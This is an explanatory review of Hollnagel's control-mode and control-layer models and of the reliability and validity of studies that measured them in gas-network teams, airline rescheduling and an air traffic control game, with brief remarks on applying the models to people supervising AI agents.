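# Measuring control modes and control layers in studies of people working with automation

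## What control modes and control layers are, and how they can be measured

The contextual control model (COCOM) and the extended control model (ECOM) describe how people use technology to control a changing situation. Erik Hollnagel, a researcher in human factors and safety, developed both during the 1990s and early 2000s. COCOM concerns how orderly control is at a given time, and it has four grades, called control modes: scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic. ECOM concerns several control loops, called control layers, that run at the same time and range from second-by-second corrections to the choice of a goal.

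Researchers have used the two models to study airline crews, air traffic controllers, car drivers, fire officers and others whose work can escalate faster than they can think it through. The researchers have to decide which mode a crew was in at a given minute, or which layer a remark belonged to, and neither decision is simple. Anyone applying the models to a person supervising an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with limited human input) would face the same decisions.

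### People and technology as one unit

Both models come from cognitive systems engineering, an approach that Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines a cognitive system as any system that can change its behaviour based on experience so as to hold off disorder, which means that it can control what it does. Most living organisms and some machines are cognitive systems.

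A joint cognitive system consists of people and their technology, whose performance researchers study as a whole. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, describes a cockpit system that includes the pilot who is flying, the pilot who is monitoring, and the aircraft's automation and technical systems. Studying the operator alone would miss much of what determines the result, because the work no longer divides neatly between people and technology. A driver, for example, cooperates with several automated functions in the car and sometimes competes with them. Lundberg and Johansson's (2020) framework for describing interaction between human operators and automated systems covers operators who hand some or all of the control to automation but remain responsible for the process. The way control is shared can change during the work.

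The wide boundary creates a problem for measurement, though, because a score for the whole system does not separate the system's behavior from the pilots' understanding of it. If the autopilot flies smoothly, the joint system may look orderly while the pilots have lost track of what the autopilot is doing.

Control, in this tradition, means using one process to steer another. COCOM represents it as a loop, which Hollnagel adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1976 account of perception as a cycle. Suppose a driver enters a bend believing that the road is dry. This understanding leads to an action, light braking. The action and a patch of ice, which the driver can't control, together produce an event, a slide. The driver feels the slide, which is feedback, and now understands that the road is icy. This leads to a different action, and the loop continues. Most real work mixes this reactive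 control, called feedback control, with feedforward, which means acting on a prediction before any error appears. A driver who had seen the frost and slowed down before the bend would have been using feedforward.

*A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, defines a driver and car together as being in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if they can avoid the unwanted outcomes of such conditions when they do. This definition is based on results rather than on how the control loop runs, whereas the control modes describe how orderly the performance is. Results and orderliness do not always match, because a disorderly driver may be lucky and an orderly one may meet a hazard that nobody could have escaped.

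### The four control modes

In the scrambled mode, the choice of the next action is unpredictable or random. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, give the example of a sudden emergency that is new to the operator, where behaviour may become impulsive or even panicky and most errors occur. In the opportunistic mode, a person chooses the next action from the present situation alone, guided by habit and by whatever stands out most, such as an alarm or a flashing light. People may also work this way on purpose, when a problem is unfamiliar and trying things out is the sensible way to learn about it.

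In the tactical mode, the person looks further ahead and plans short-term actions using known rules and procedures, but still extrapolates these plans from what is happening now. In the strategic mode, the person has a longer horizon, works towards higher-level goals, and considers what has to be in place before an action can succeed.

Hollnagel and Woods distinguished the modes by four parameters in their 2005 book on joint cognitive systems. *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) has the fullest version of their table, whose entries are listed below.

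| Control mode | Subjectively available time | Number of goals | Selection of action | Evaluation of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Inadequate | One, which may have nothing to do with the task | Random | Rudimentary |
| Opportunistic | Just adequate | One or two, in competition | From habit and association | Concrete |
| Tactical | Adequate | Several, but limited | From plans and experience | Detailed |
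| Strategic | Abundant | Several | From models and predictions | Elaborate |

Subjectively available time is how much time people feel they have. Evaluation of outcome is how thoroughly they check what their last action achieved. The entries are ranked adjectives with no thresholds between them, so an observer has to decide where "adequate" time becomes "just adequate", or what makes an evaluation "detailed" rather than merely "concrete". In a 1993 passage that Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues quote in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Hollnagel thought it reasonable to see control as a continuous dimension. On that view, the four modes are convenient points on a scale, and some periods of work will fall between two of them.

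Sources disagree more than the table suggests about whether a higher mode is better. In 1993 Hollnagel expected strategic control to be more efficient and robust, and called it "the ideal to strive for". Lindbom and colleagues stress that Hollnagel and Woods did not present any mode as preferable to another, because the right level of control depends on the context and moving between modes is part of how people adapt. Researchers can score a low mode as poor work only if strategic control is always best. If the best mode depends on the context, a team that drops its long-range planning to get people out of a burning building may be doing exactly what it should, so researchers also need to judge which mode the situation called for before they can assess quality.

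### Time and the loss of control

Time is the main thing that moves people between modes. In Hollnagel's account of 2002, thinking and acting both take time, and they happen where time is limited. Two durations matter: the time a person needs to evaluate the situation, and the time needed to select an action. Both have to fit into the time available before the situation changes. Control is at risk when

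time to evaluate + time to select > time available.

In an invented example, a tank will overflow in 60 seconds, and the operator needs 40 seconds to work out why the level is rising and another 30 to choose between two valves. The operator is therefore 10 seconds short. The operator could cut the diagnosis short and close the nearer valve, which is a move towards opportunistic control, or first slow the inflow to gain time, which keeps a more orderly mode possible. Another operator who has seen this fault before may need only 10 seconds for the diagnosis and so have enough time from the start.

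Losing control can leave a person with less time, which can reduce control further. Stanton and colleagues explain that, in the model, a person in the scrambled mode who takes a wrong action ends up further from the goal with less time left, and panics. If the action is right, the person gets closer to the goal, feels that there is more time, and gains control. How much time people feel they have depends on the actual time, how fast the process changes, their competence, support from the organisation and the interface. Hollnagel also expected people to move through neighbouring modes in order, for example from tactical to opportunistic to scrambled, with some direct jumps between tactical and scrambled.

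Lindbom and colleagues work out how a shortage of time affects each sign of control. People search for less information, or stop searching. They take the first acceptable option instead of comparing several. They cannot follow a suitable procedure, because they have no time to assess which one applies. An alarm interrupts whatever they are doing, and they react without first examining its causes. Their goals shrink to a single basic one, such as avoiding injury. Their predictions get worse, and they no longer check the results of their actions.

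This makes the model coherent, but it also means that the table's four columns are not independent evidence. Available time both helps define a mode and affects the other three parameters. A researcher who finds that all four fall together under time pressure has found something the model already assumes.

### The four control layers

A driver can steer, overtake a lorry, watch the fuel gauge and worry about arriving late within the same few seconds. Earlier models of driving could not easily represent this. John Michon's influential 1985 model had three levels of driving task (strategic, tactical and operational) and required a mechanism for switching control from one level to another. Hollnagel and colleagues objected that this puts control on only one level at a time. In a project at the carmaker Saab, they developed the Driver-in-Control model, in which four loops run simultaneously,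 each with the same basic cycle of intention, action and outcome.

| Control layer | What it covers in driving | Demand on attention | How often | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choosing the destination and criteria for the drive | High, concentrated | Seldom, mostly before the journey | Minutes |
| Monitoring | Following the route; keeping track of signs, traffic, hazards and the car's condition | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Regular for the car, continuous for traffic | Ten minutes to the whole journey |
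| Regulating | Setting a target speed and a position relative to other traffic; overtaking | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Very often in town, less in the country | One second to one minute |
| Tracking | Steering; holding the chosen speed and distance | None | Continuous | Under one second |

The higher layers set goals for the lower ones, and feedback usually passes from the lower layers to the higher ones. Tracking is almost entirely feedback control, and skilled drivers do it with little effort. Targeting is feedforward control, and drivers judge their progress towards the destination only loosely, sometimes only from a sudden uneasy feeling about where they are.

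The control loops are connected, so a change at one layer can affect the others. A driver who learns that the ferry leaves half an hour earlier than expected has a new goal at the targeting layer, and may start to overtake where it is risky. In the other direction, an automatic safety system that applies the brakes disturbs tracking, then regulating and, if the disturbance is large enough, monitoring. Hollnagel and colleagues consider control effective only when the driver and car are in control on all four layers at the same time.

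The theory does not require exactly four control layers. Hollnagel and Woods wrote in 2005 that it was crucial to their approach to assume several layers, but not any exact number. Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five layers before settling on four, with slightly different names for the cockpit. So when a study reports that crews were active on four layers, the number reflects the researchers' choice. The informative findings are about what people did on each layer and how one layer affected another.

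### Why a mode is not a layer

A control mode is a rating of how orderly performance was over a period. Control layers are categories of activity based on purpose, and the activities overlap in time. The driver hurrying for the ferry is active on all four layers, and may be in the opportunistic mode on all of them. An observer coding for modes assigns a single mode to each stretch of time, called a coding interval, so a session can be plotted as a line that rises and falls. Coding for layers produces several parallel streams of activity.

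The terms are easy to confuse. Michon's "strategic" and "tactical" are levels of task, much closer to Hollnagel's layers than to his modes of the same names. Hollnagel and colleagues also introduce the four layers, tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting, as "modes or levels of control".

If each layer is a separate control loop, a person's control could be orderly on one layer and disorderly on another. For example, a driver may hold the lane perfectly without knowing where the road leads. A researcher who assigns a single mode to that minute of driving has to average over the difference or favour one layer without saying so.

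### From signs to a measurement

An observer cannot read a control mode or a control layer directly from a recording. Both models describe performance, not a mental mechanism that an instrument might detect. Lindbom and colleagues divided the signs of a control mode into observable and unobservable ones. The signs they considered observable were how people look for information, whether they compare options, whether they follow a procedure and whether a strong signal such as an alarm captures their attention. The signs they considered unobservable were the number of goals, the subjectively available time, the evaluation of outcomes, the selection of action and the plans people have available. The first four of these are the parameters that define the modes in Hollnagel and Woods's table, so any observer who assigns a mode has to infer it from indirect signs. Woltjer and colleagues called their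 own classification a "subjective assessment".

Steering is visibly different from choosing a destination, but the control layers between them are harder to tell apart because the same behaviour can serve several purposes. For example, a driver may glance at the speedometer to hold a speed, to decide on a new one, or to work out when the car will arrive. The coder needs to know the work well enough to infer the purpose.

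Researchers have tried six main methods of measurement. In observer coding, someone watches a recording and assigns categories to it, as Stanton and colleagues did for each minute of video of teams running a simulated gas network. In self-rating, participants make the judgement themselves. Feigh and colleagues briefed participants on the four modes, then asked them to mark the one they had mostly used on a ten-point scale. The same researchers also tried logs and timing, recording mouse clicks, key presses and requests for information in the hope of identifying a mode during the work. A fourth method uses speech, either what crew members tell each other or think-aloud reports, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task. A fifth uses signals from the body. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, compared control modes with near-infrared measurements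 of brain activity in people doing several simulated tasks at once. Finally, instead of examining behaviour, an analyst can rate working conditions such as training and time pressure and infer the mode that those conditions make likely. Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method works this way, although Woltjer and colleagues note that Hollnagel has since called it obsolete.

Any of these measures is worth using only if it is reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if the same material gets the same result, whoever codes it and whenever they do so. Researchers usually test the reliability of observer coding by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent observers choose the same category, corrected where possible for chance matches. A measure is valid if it captures what it is named after, rather than something else that varies with it.

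A measure can be reliable without being valid. If two observers both recorded "scrambled" whenever voices rose, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would be measuring loudness. Measures of control mode are more likely to pick up workload, time pressure or skill at the task instead, all of which tend to change when the mode does. There is no record of the true mode to check the observers' answers against, but researchers can test whether the measured mode changes as the model predicts, for instance by becoming less orderly when they shorten the time limit. This test is weaker if the person assigning the modes knows about the time limit, because a shortage of time is already one of the reasons for assigning a lower mode.

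## Gas-network teams coded minute by minute from video

In 2001 Stanton and colleagues published what they called the first independent test of the contextual control model. They tested whether an observer could reliably sort a team's behaviour into the four modes, and whether teams moved between the modes in the order Hollnagel expected. They also varied where the teams worked and what display they used, to see whether these changed how long teams spent in each mode.

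### The task and the teams

Teams of four ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each member managed one area, using a regulator, which set how much gas flowed into the area, and a holder, which stored gas. Demand could change at any time, and participants learned of a change only after it had happened. They had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar, and as close to 10 as they could. They also had to use the holder as little as possible and finish the simulated day with as much gas in stock as at the start.

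Changing the total flow into the network carried a heavy financial penalty, so a member who opened the regulator whenever demand rose could cost the team money. If another area cut its intake by the same amount at the same time, the total stayed the same and the team avoided the penalty. Members could act alone, but the best solutions required them to plan together.

Twelve of the 24 teams each worked together in one room, and the members of the other twelve worked in separate places, linked by video and telephone. Six teams in each group had a realistic display, a three-dimensional picture of the pipes, valves and gas holder. The other six had an abstract display, a hexagon whose corners stood for six quantities such as minimum pressure and the balance between supply and demand. A regular green hexagon marked the ideal state, and a red one showed the state predicted for the end of the day.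 The more distorted the red hexagon was, the further the network was predicted to be from its targets.

Of the 96 participants, 73 were students, and about half had never worked in engineering. *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains* (Ashleigh, 2002) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Six more teams went through the training but dropped out before the main task, because members could not apply their knowledge to it or were reluctant to continue. The 24 remaining teams had all coped with the training, so they probably spent less time in the scrambled mode than unselected novices would have.

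### One coder and a check on three tapes

One researcher watched the tapes and gave each minute a mode, using only the picture and sound. The coding covered roughly 1,400 minutes, some of which the researchers charted separately because the team members did not interact at all. Nobody asked the participants how much time they felt they had or what goals they were pursuing, so the coder had to infer this from their talk and actions. Lindbom and colleagues, however, later classed both perceived available time and goals as unobservable.

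Stanton and colleagues describe the four modes but don't list the behaviours they used to assign each minute to a mode. They give one example, in which some separated teams with the abstract display started to act only after the first couple of steps of the simulation, when they found that their hexagon was badly out of shape. The researchers call this typical opportunistic control. Anyone repeating the study would have to write most of the coding rules themselves.

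To check reliability, a second researcher trained in the same scheme coded three randomly chosen tapes. Spearman's rho between the two sets of codes was 0.793 (p<0.001), which gave Stanton and colleagues a high degree of confidence in the categories. Rho is a rank correlation, so it shows that the coders tended to place the same minutes higher or lower on the scale, but they could still have chosen different modes. The p-value rules out only the absence of any relation, which was unlikely anyway for two people with the same training. The three tapes were an eighth of the material and could not have covered all four conditions.

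### How the conditions differed

Stanton and colleagues compared the conditions two at a time with the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses the teams' rank order, and found five significant differences. With six teams in each condition, there are 36 ways to pair a team from one with a team from the other. U counts the pairs that go against the overall difference, with a tie counting as half, so a U of 0 means the two groups do not overlap.

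| Mode | More time in this mode | Less time in this mode | U | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Same room, abstract display | Separated, abstract display | 2.5 | <0.01 |
| Tactical | Same room, realistic display | Separated, abstract display | 0.5 | <0.005 |
| Opportunistic | Separated, abstract display | Separated, realistic display | 2.5 | <0.01 |
| Scrambled | Separated, realistic display | Same room, abstract display | 1.0 | <0.005 |
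| Scrambled | Separated, realistic display | Same room, realistic display | 2.5 | <0.01 |

These are large differences. In the second row, for example, the same-room team had more tactical minutes in 35 of the 36 matches and tied in the other. Two of the five comparisons change both location and display, so they can't show which one mattered. The other three change only one. Sharing a room went with more tactical control when teams had the abstract display, and with less scrambled control when they had the realistic one. Among separated teams, the abstract display went with more opportunistic control.

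The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Four conditions make six pairs, and testing each pair on four modes makes 24 comparisons. Stanton and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires a smaller p-value as the number of comparisons grows, but they do not state how many comparisons they corrected for. Correcting for all 24 would require p to be below about 0.0021. With six teams per condition, even two groups that do not overlap give an exact two-sided p of about 0.0022, so no difference could have met that threshold.

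A bigger problem is that the coder depended on hearing people talk. *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, a companion paper by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues with the same design and matching participant numbers, reports that six of the twelve separated teams had periods with no interaction, while none of the same-room teams did. Some separated teams began with several minutes of silence. A participant who is quietly working out the next three changes to the regulator may be planning well, but the tape would show nothing to code as tactical. Stanton and colleagues suggest that silence may explain why separated teams spent less time in the tactical and strategic modes. They treat the difference as a real one in how the teams exercised control, but it could equally arise because a camera and a microphone don't pick up silent planning.

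### The order of the modes

For the second question, the researchers counted every change from one mode to another across all 24 teams.

| Pair of modes | Neighbours? | Moves to the less orderly mode | Moves to the more orderly mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | Yes | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | Yes | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | Yes | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic | No | 2 | 0 |
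| Tactical and scrambled | No | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | No | 0 | 0 |

Of the 280 transitions, 275 were between neighbouring modes. Only about 165 would have been between neighbours if a team leaving one mode had been equally likely to enter any of the other three. The result clearly fits Hollnagel's prediction that people lose and regain control step by step. If the four modes had been unrelated styles of working, teams should often have jumped from strategic to opportunistic control, or from scrambled back to tactical.

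The coder knew the predicted order, which could have biased the coding. Many minutes must have been ambiguous, and someone who has just coded a tactical minute and expects control to fall one step at a time has a reason to code the next ambiguous minute as opportunistic rather than scrambled. The reliability check does not guard against this bias, because the second researcher had learned the same scheme and could have had the same expectation. Coding the minutes in shuffled order would have removed much of the problem, but it would also have made plans harder to recognise, because each minute would be seen without the ones around it.

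Even an unbiased coder might have produced a similar table. If someone labels a room's temperature every minute as cold, cool, warm or hot, nearly all the changes will be between neighbouring labels because temperature changes gradually. The transition table is good evidence that the coded modes lie on a scale and that teams usually moved along it slowly compared with the one-minute coding interval. It does not show that the four modes are distinct states with real boundaries.

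Stanton and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the model predicts. In their introduction, they allow direct moves between tactical and scrambled control in both directions, but in their results they count the three moves from tactical to scrambled as contrary to the model, along with the two from strategic to opportunistic. Under the rule in the introduction, only the latter two are exceptions, which makes the fit look better but the prediction less demanding. Teams hardly used the shortcut that Hollnagel allowed for. They left the scrambled mode 45 times and never went straight to tactical control. The simulation may not have contained a shock sudden enough to cause such jumps. Stanton and colleagues offer this as one reason why no team moved directly between strategic and scrambled control. Their other reason is "the vagaries of the categorisation scheme".

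The table contains little data on the strategic mode, the top of the scale, since only 24 of the 280 transitions began or ended there. Teams left that mode for another 19 times but entered it from another only 5 times, so at least 14 spells of strategic control must have started at the beginning of a session or after a silence. Teams entered opportunistic control more often than they left it, 134 times compared with 121. Stanton and colleagues cite the many recoveries from scrambled and opportunistic control as evidence that teams did not gradually deteriorate over the hour. This is a fair reading for the lower three modes, but teams seldom returned to strategic control after leaving it.

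On average, a team changed mode about 12 times, or once every five minutes. Each step of the simulation also lasted five minutes. Ashleigh explains that teams had this long to decide what to change before the simulated clock moved forward four hours. Some of the switches between tactical and opportunistic control may therefore reflect the timing of the task, with teams reacting to new figures and then planning once they had dealt with them. Stanton and colleagues don't report when in each step the mode changes occurred, or whether a few teams made a large share of them.

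### Whether better control meant better results

Stanton and colleagues assume that tactical control is more desirable than scrambled control, and on that basis recommend putting members of a control-room team in the same room. They report no statistical test of whether teams in higher modes ran the network better. They report that the best team worked in one room with the abstract display, and attribute its success to constant planning, evaluation and feedback. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on video of one team, and they give no comparison with teams that planned as much and did worse.

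They also do not say that the coders were blind to condition. Blinding them to location would have been nearly impossible, since anyone watching could see whether the four people were in the same room. A coder who expected separated teams to struggle could have coded doubtful minutes to fit that expectation.

In the companion paper, same-room teams ran the network significantly closer to the optimum cost than separated teams did (F(1,20) = 5.605, p<0.05), while the type of display made no significant difference. Stanton and colleagues list both lower costs and greater tactical control as advantages of sharing a room. Both could follow from easier conversation, without either causing the other. With a cost and a count of tactical minutes for each team, the researchers could have checked whether more tactical teams also had lower costs, ideally among teams working in the same condition.

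Ashleigh's breakdown by condition gives mixed support to the idea that higher modes go with better results. Separated teams with the realistic display did worst, missing the optimum cost by more than £32,000 on average, against about £12,000 for same-room teams with the abstract display. The worst performers also had the most scrambled control in the comparisons above, as the model would suggest. But separated teams with the abstract display came closer to the optimum cost than same-room teams with the realistic display, even though the same-room teams had far more tactical minutes, the largest such difference in the experiment. Ashleigh does not report the cost difference between these two groups as significant, and her analysis treats the 96 participants as independent although they worked in teams of four.

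### An earlier study in working control rooms

Two of the researchers had already tried a different set of categories on professionals. In *A field study of team working in a new human supervisory control*, Stanton and Ashleigh (2000) studied control rooms at an energy distribution company. The teams used the same technology but differed in how long they had existed and how they were organised, and the researchers visited some in summer and others in winter. They sorted behaviour into five categories: planning, awareness (keeping track of the system's state), sharing (passing on that knowledge), system-driven activity (responding to the system in real time) and everything else.

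Teams studied in winter did more planning and awareness activity than those studied in summer. Teams less than three months old shared more information than teams over ten months old, perhaps because their members were still getting to know one another. One of the hierarchical teams spent more time on system-driven activity than a flatter team studied in the same season.

These categories are easier to apply than control modes because coders only have to identify what people are doing, not judge how orderly it is. However, they are hard to translate into modes. In their 2001 paper, Stanton and colleagues equate planning and awareness with strategic control, and system-driven activity with reactive control. Sharing has no obvious equivalent, because a team can do it while calmly preparing for the evening peak or while shouting readings across the room in a crisis.

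In the 2001 account, Stanton and colleagues also overgeneralize the finding about team structure. They attribute more system-driven work to hierarchical teams in general, but Stanton and Ashleigh had reported this for only one hierarchical team. Stanton and colleagues then suggest that flatter teams may perform better, citing Hollnagel's view that strategic control is superior to reactive control. They cite no measurements of how well either kind of team ran the network.

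## Airline rescheduling: self-ratings compared with computer logs

Unlike the gas-network researchers, Feigh and colleagues asked participants in their airline scheduling experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology to rate their own control mode. They also checked the ratings against computer logs, which would not interrupt anyone's work. They presented the experiment at a conference in 2005 and published a journal article on the task, *Contextual Control Modes During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, in 2007.

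At a large US airline, one operations manager may look after a region or fleet with 40 to 50 departures an hour. When bad weather or a fault upsets the schedule, the manager delays or cancels flights, swaps aircraft and calls in reserve crews. A manager may compare many ways of limiting the delays on a quiet day, but simply run the whole fleet an hour late on a busy day with major disruption. Observing managers at work led the researchers to suspect that these were different control modes.

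### The task and the ratings

The participants were undergraduates who had never scheduled flights. The researchers report 16 participants but list 12 men and 5 women, which makes 17. Each participant managed a small airline with four airports, four aircraft and 12 to 16 flights. Weather or a maintenance problem had disrupted the schedule, and the participant had to repair it while stranding as few passengers as possible and following a few rules, such as ending all flights by midnight.

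After a training run, participants did four runs with time limits of 18, 13, 8 and 3 minutes, in an order that varied from person to person. Two minutes into another eight-minute run, they learned that an aircraft was diverting to another airport because of a bomb threat. This run always came last so that nobody would expect a surprise in the earlier ones.

Some useful information was not on the computer. It represented facts that a real manager would have to request from someone elsewhere, and getting it took time. Participants could finish the task without it, so the researchers reasoned that anyone who asked for it probably felt there was enough time for tactical or strategic control.

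At the end of each run, participants wrote down their solution and the number of passengers it stranded. They then marked the mode they had used for most of the run on a scale from 1 to 10, with scrambled at 1, opportunistic at 4, tactical at 7 and strategic at 10. They also said whether they had changed mode during the run.

Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a widely used questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the task felt), effort, frustration and the person's own performance. Researchers often combine the six into one workload score, but Feigh and colleagues analysed them separately.

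### What the ratings followed

The time limit affected the self-rated mode (F=5.348, p=0.008). Participants rated themselves lower with 3 minutes than with 13 (p=0.017) or 18 (p=0.007), but no other pair of time limits differed significantly. The scale therefore detected a severe shortage of time but not any finer differences. Ratings also depended on which disruption participants handled (F=3.989, p=0.024), which fits Hollnagel's model, since eight minutes may be enough for one problem and too little for another.

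The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each workload measure added to the prediction of control mode. Frustration and self-rated performance helped to predict the mode, but mental demand and effort did not. They took this as support for Hollnagel's view that a control mode is more than a direct consequence of workload.

This is weak evidence that mode and effort are unrelated. The regression included all six TLX scales and two measures of behaviour at once. If people who report high mental demand also tend to report high effort, neither scale may add much to the regression, even when each is related to the mode. With so few participants, the analysis could also miss a moderate relation. A later experiment, *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking* (2024), did find that tactical control took less effort than scrambled control, judging by pupil size and how long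 the eyes rested on one point.

A general feeling about the run could explain why participants' mode ratings were linked with their ratings of frustration and performance. Participants rated their mode just after writing down how many passengers they had stranded. Someone who had just recorded a large number had a reason to choose "scrambled", however orderly the work had been. The briefing had also used Hollnagel's descriptions of the modes. If it included his view of strategic control as the ideal, a high rating would have been a way to say that the run had gone well.

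After the bomb-threat diversion, 10 of the 16 participants reported that they had changed mode, but the researchers found no significant effect of the diversion on reported changes of mode. They do not say how many participants reported a change in the ordinary runs, so the 10 cannot be compared with a baseline. The question may also have been leading, because the researchers had explained that there were different modes to move between and asked it just after an obvious surprise. Frustration was the only measure significantly related to reported changes, and it was higher when participants reported a change in either direction.

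The diversion affected ratings of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, so participants noticed it. It had no significant effect on the quality of their solutions or on how much outside information they used. The diversion run always came last and used the same scenario, so practice, tiredness or the scenario itself could have influenced any of these comparisons.

Feigh and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of several results.

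| Possible relation | Evidence for it | Evidence or statement against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and use of outside information | Significant in a regression; mentioned in the conclusion | The discussion lists it among the indicators that failed to predict the mode |
| Mode and temporal demand | Significant in the same regression; mentioned in the conclusion | The discussion names only frustration and performance as significant TLX predictors |
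| Mode and quality of the solution | Scrambled and opportunistic runs differed (p=0.033) | A test across all the modes found no significant difference |
| Mode and the diversion | A regression that included the diversion was significant (p<0.001) | A direct test found no significant effect |

The conflict over temporal demand matters most for the theory because temporal demand is the TLX scale closest to subjectively available time. The reported regression supports the link, but the researchers do not explain why they leave it out of their discussion. There, they also list the time limit among the indicators that failed to predict the mode, although it had a clear effect in the first analysis.

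The evidence in the last two rows is weak. Scrambled against opportunistic is one of six possible pairs of modes, and a Bonferroni correction for six tests would require p to be below about 0.008. The regression in the last row also included the time limit and the use of outside information, so the regression as a whole could be significant even if the diversion contributed nothing. The researchers also don't say whether their regressions accounted for each participant supplying several ratings. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, and treating them as independent can make p-values too small.

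### Why the clicks did not reveal the mode

The average time between mouse clicks did not predict the self-rated mode, but it did predict frustration (F=6.111, p=0.016). Software also recorded requests for information from the computer and presses of the delete key, but the researchers give separate results only for the timing of clicks.

The average time between clicks could miss a participant's control mode. Suppose two participants click every two seconds, one jumping between flights in a panic and the other checking each aircraft's next departure before choosing which to swap. Two others stop for half a minute, one to plan and the other because nothing comes to mind. The averages would match within each pair although the modes differ. A log of which flights people opened, and whether they returned to an earlier option, might help distinguish the modes. Logs of how people supervise AI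 agents would have the same problem, because a quick approval can follow either careful preparation or none.

Use of outside information looked more promising, but it was strongly correlated with the time limit (r=0.653, p<0.001), with which it shared about 43% of its variation. People with three minutes had little time to wait for an answer, whatever mode they were in. Outside information helped to predict the mode in a regression alongside the TLX scales, but that regression did not include the time limit, so the number of requests may only have reflected how long people had. A better test would compare participants who had the same time limit, to see whether those who asked for more information also rated themselves higher.

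No observer coded the runs, so the self-rating was the only standard against which to judge the log, and when the two disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong. Participants also gave only one rating for an 18-minute run, whereas Stanton and colleagues' coder would have given it 18 codes. Someone who spent nine minutes confused and nine carrying out a good plan had no obvious rating to give. The failure of the click measure therefore shows only that one crude summary of behaviour did not match one retrospective judgement. A richer log might still track the control mode from minute to minute.

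### Attempting more than the time allowed

Solutions did not consistently improve as people rated themselves in higher control modes. The researchers ranked the four best solutions to each problem from 1 to 4, gave any other workable solution a 5, and gave invalid or incomplete ones a 6. Many of the poor results came from people who rated their control as scrambled, but many others came from people who reported opportunistic control when they had eight minutes, or tactical control when they had three or 13 minutes.

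Feigh and colleagues suggest that some of these participants had misjudged the time and attempted a mode they could not carry through. They point to a 2002 replanning study by Johnson, Kuchar and Oman, in which participants sometimes appeared to switch to approaches too ambitious for the time provided. With three minutes left, for example, a participant who starts comparing every possible aircraft swap may have no valid schedule at the end. Another who immediately cancels the most disrupted flight may strand more passengers than necessary but still produce a schedule that works. The scoring ranked an unfinished plan below any workable one, which is reasonable because real airline work has similar deadlines.

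The explanation suits the three-minute runs better than the 13-minute ones, because 13 minutes was the second-longest limit and tactical control does not seem overambitious there. The researchers had not decided in advance which mode suited each limit, so the argument can become circular. A mode could be judged too high because the result was poor, and then be used to explain that result. They could have avoided this by instructing some participants to follow a simple procedure and others to compare several plans, then checking which group did better at each time limit. The participants may also have rated themselves wrongly. A novice who worked haphazardly but felt organised would appear in the data as a tactical participant with a bad result.

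*Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich, 2026) compared the same people across conditions. More planful control was associated with better performance when people felt they had ample mental resources and the task was complex. Performance fell when people chose a planful mode despite feeling short of resources.

### A prototype with support for three modes

The failure of the click measure influenced what Feigh built next. A decision aid would need a reliable indicator of its user's mode to change its display automatically, and the experiment had not found one. In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett therefore proposed letting managers choose the type of support themselves. They based the design on their observations of managers at work. Their 2010 paper *Modeling Work for Cognitive Work Support System Design in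 Operational Control Centers* explains how the control modes helped them organise the different patterns of activity they had seen.

The proposed system would support three control modes. For opportunistic control, it might pick out the flight in most trouble and let the manager delay or cancel it with one click. It would also warn the manager if a solution failed to meet a minimum requirement. For tactical control, it would help the manager follow a procedure, warn the manager when the procedure no longer applied, and check the result. For strategic control, it would compare many solutions, and the manager would decide how much weight to give factors such as passenger delay or aircraft use. The system had no version for scrambled control because the designers considered opportunistic control the lowest level that a system could support.

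Asking managers to choose relies on self-assessment more than the student experiment justifies. The students rated themselves after the timed task had ended. A manager would have to recognise a change of mode while still dealing with disrupted flights, and would probably have the least attention to spare when the simplest display was most useful. Feigh and Pritchett say only that people could assess their own mode "to some degree".

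Feigh wrote a 2008 doctoral thesis on support systems for airline operations and reported on a prototype in *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems* (2011). When experts used the prototype, their patterns of activity differed clearly between control modes. Designs made for one mode supported work in that mode but disrupted work in others.

This result is more encouraging for measurement than the student experiment because it suggests that the modes differ in how people organise their work, even if average clicking speed does not reveal it. The disruption is particularly informative because, if the modes were only labels for how well people thought they were doing, there would be little reason to expect a display that helps in one mode to disrupt work in another. But a display also shapes behaviour directly. Whatever mode the user is in,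 a one-click cancel button encourages short sequences of action and a comparison table encourages long ones. To show that activity patterns can serve as a measure, researchers would need to test whether observers could identify the mode from recordings of a single display without knowing the time limit.

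## Control modes under rising demand: an air traffic control game and two-person teams

The airline researchers suspected that some participants had attempted more orderly control than they could carry through, but they had no separate measure of what each person could manage. Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich, at Iowa State University, added such a measure in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure*. They asked people playing an air traffic control game about their control mode and how much mental capacity they felt they had available, then compared the answers with performance data from the game's logs.

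### The game and the questionnaires

Thirty-seven people played the game over three sessions and at four levels of demand. If everyone played each level in each session, each person completed 12 runs, for a total of 444. The study used session number as a measure of experience.

Hollnagel's model gives a reason to study both demand and experience. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) reduces the choice of control mode in that model to how much time people feel they have and how familiar the situation is. Heavier traffic should leave a player feeling short of time, and practice should make the traffic more familiar.

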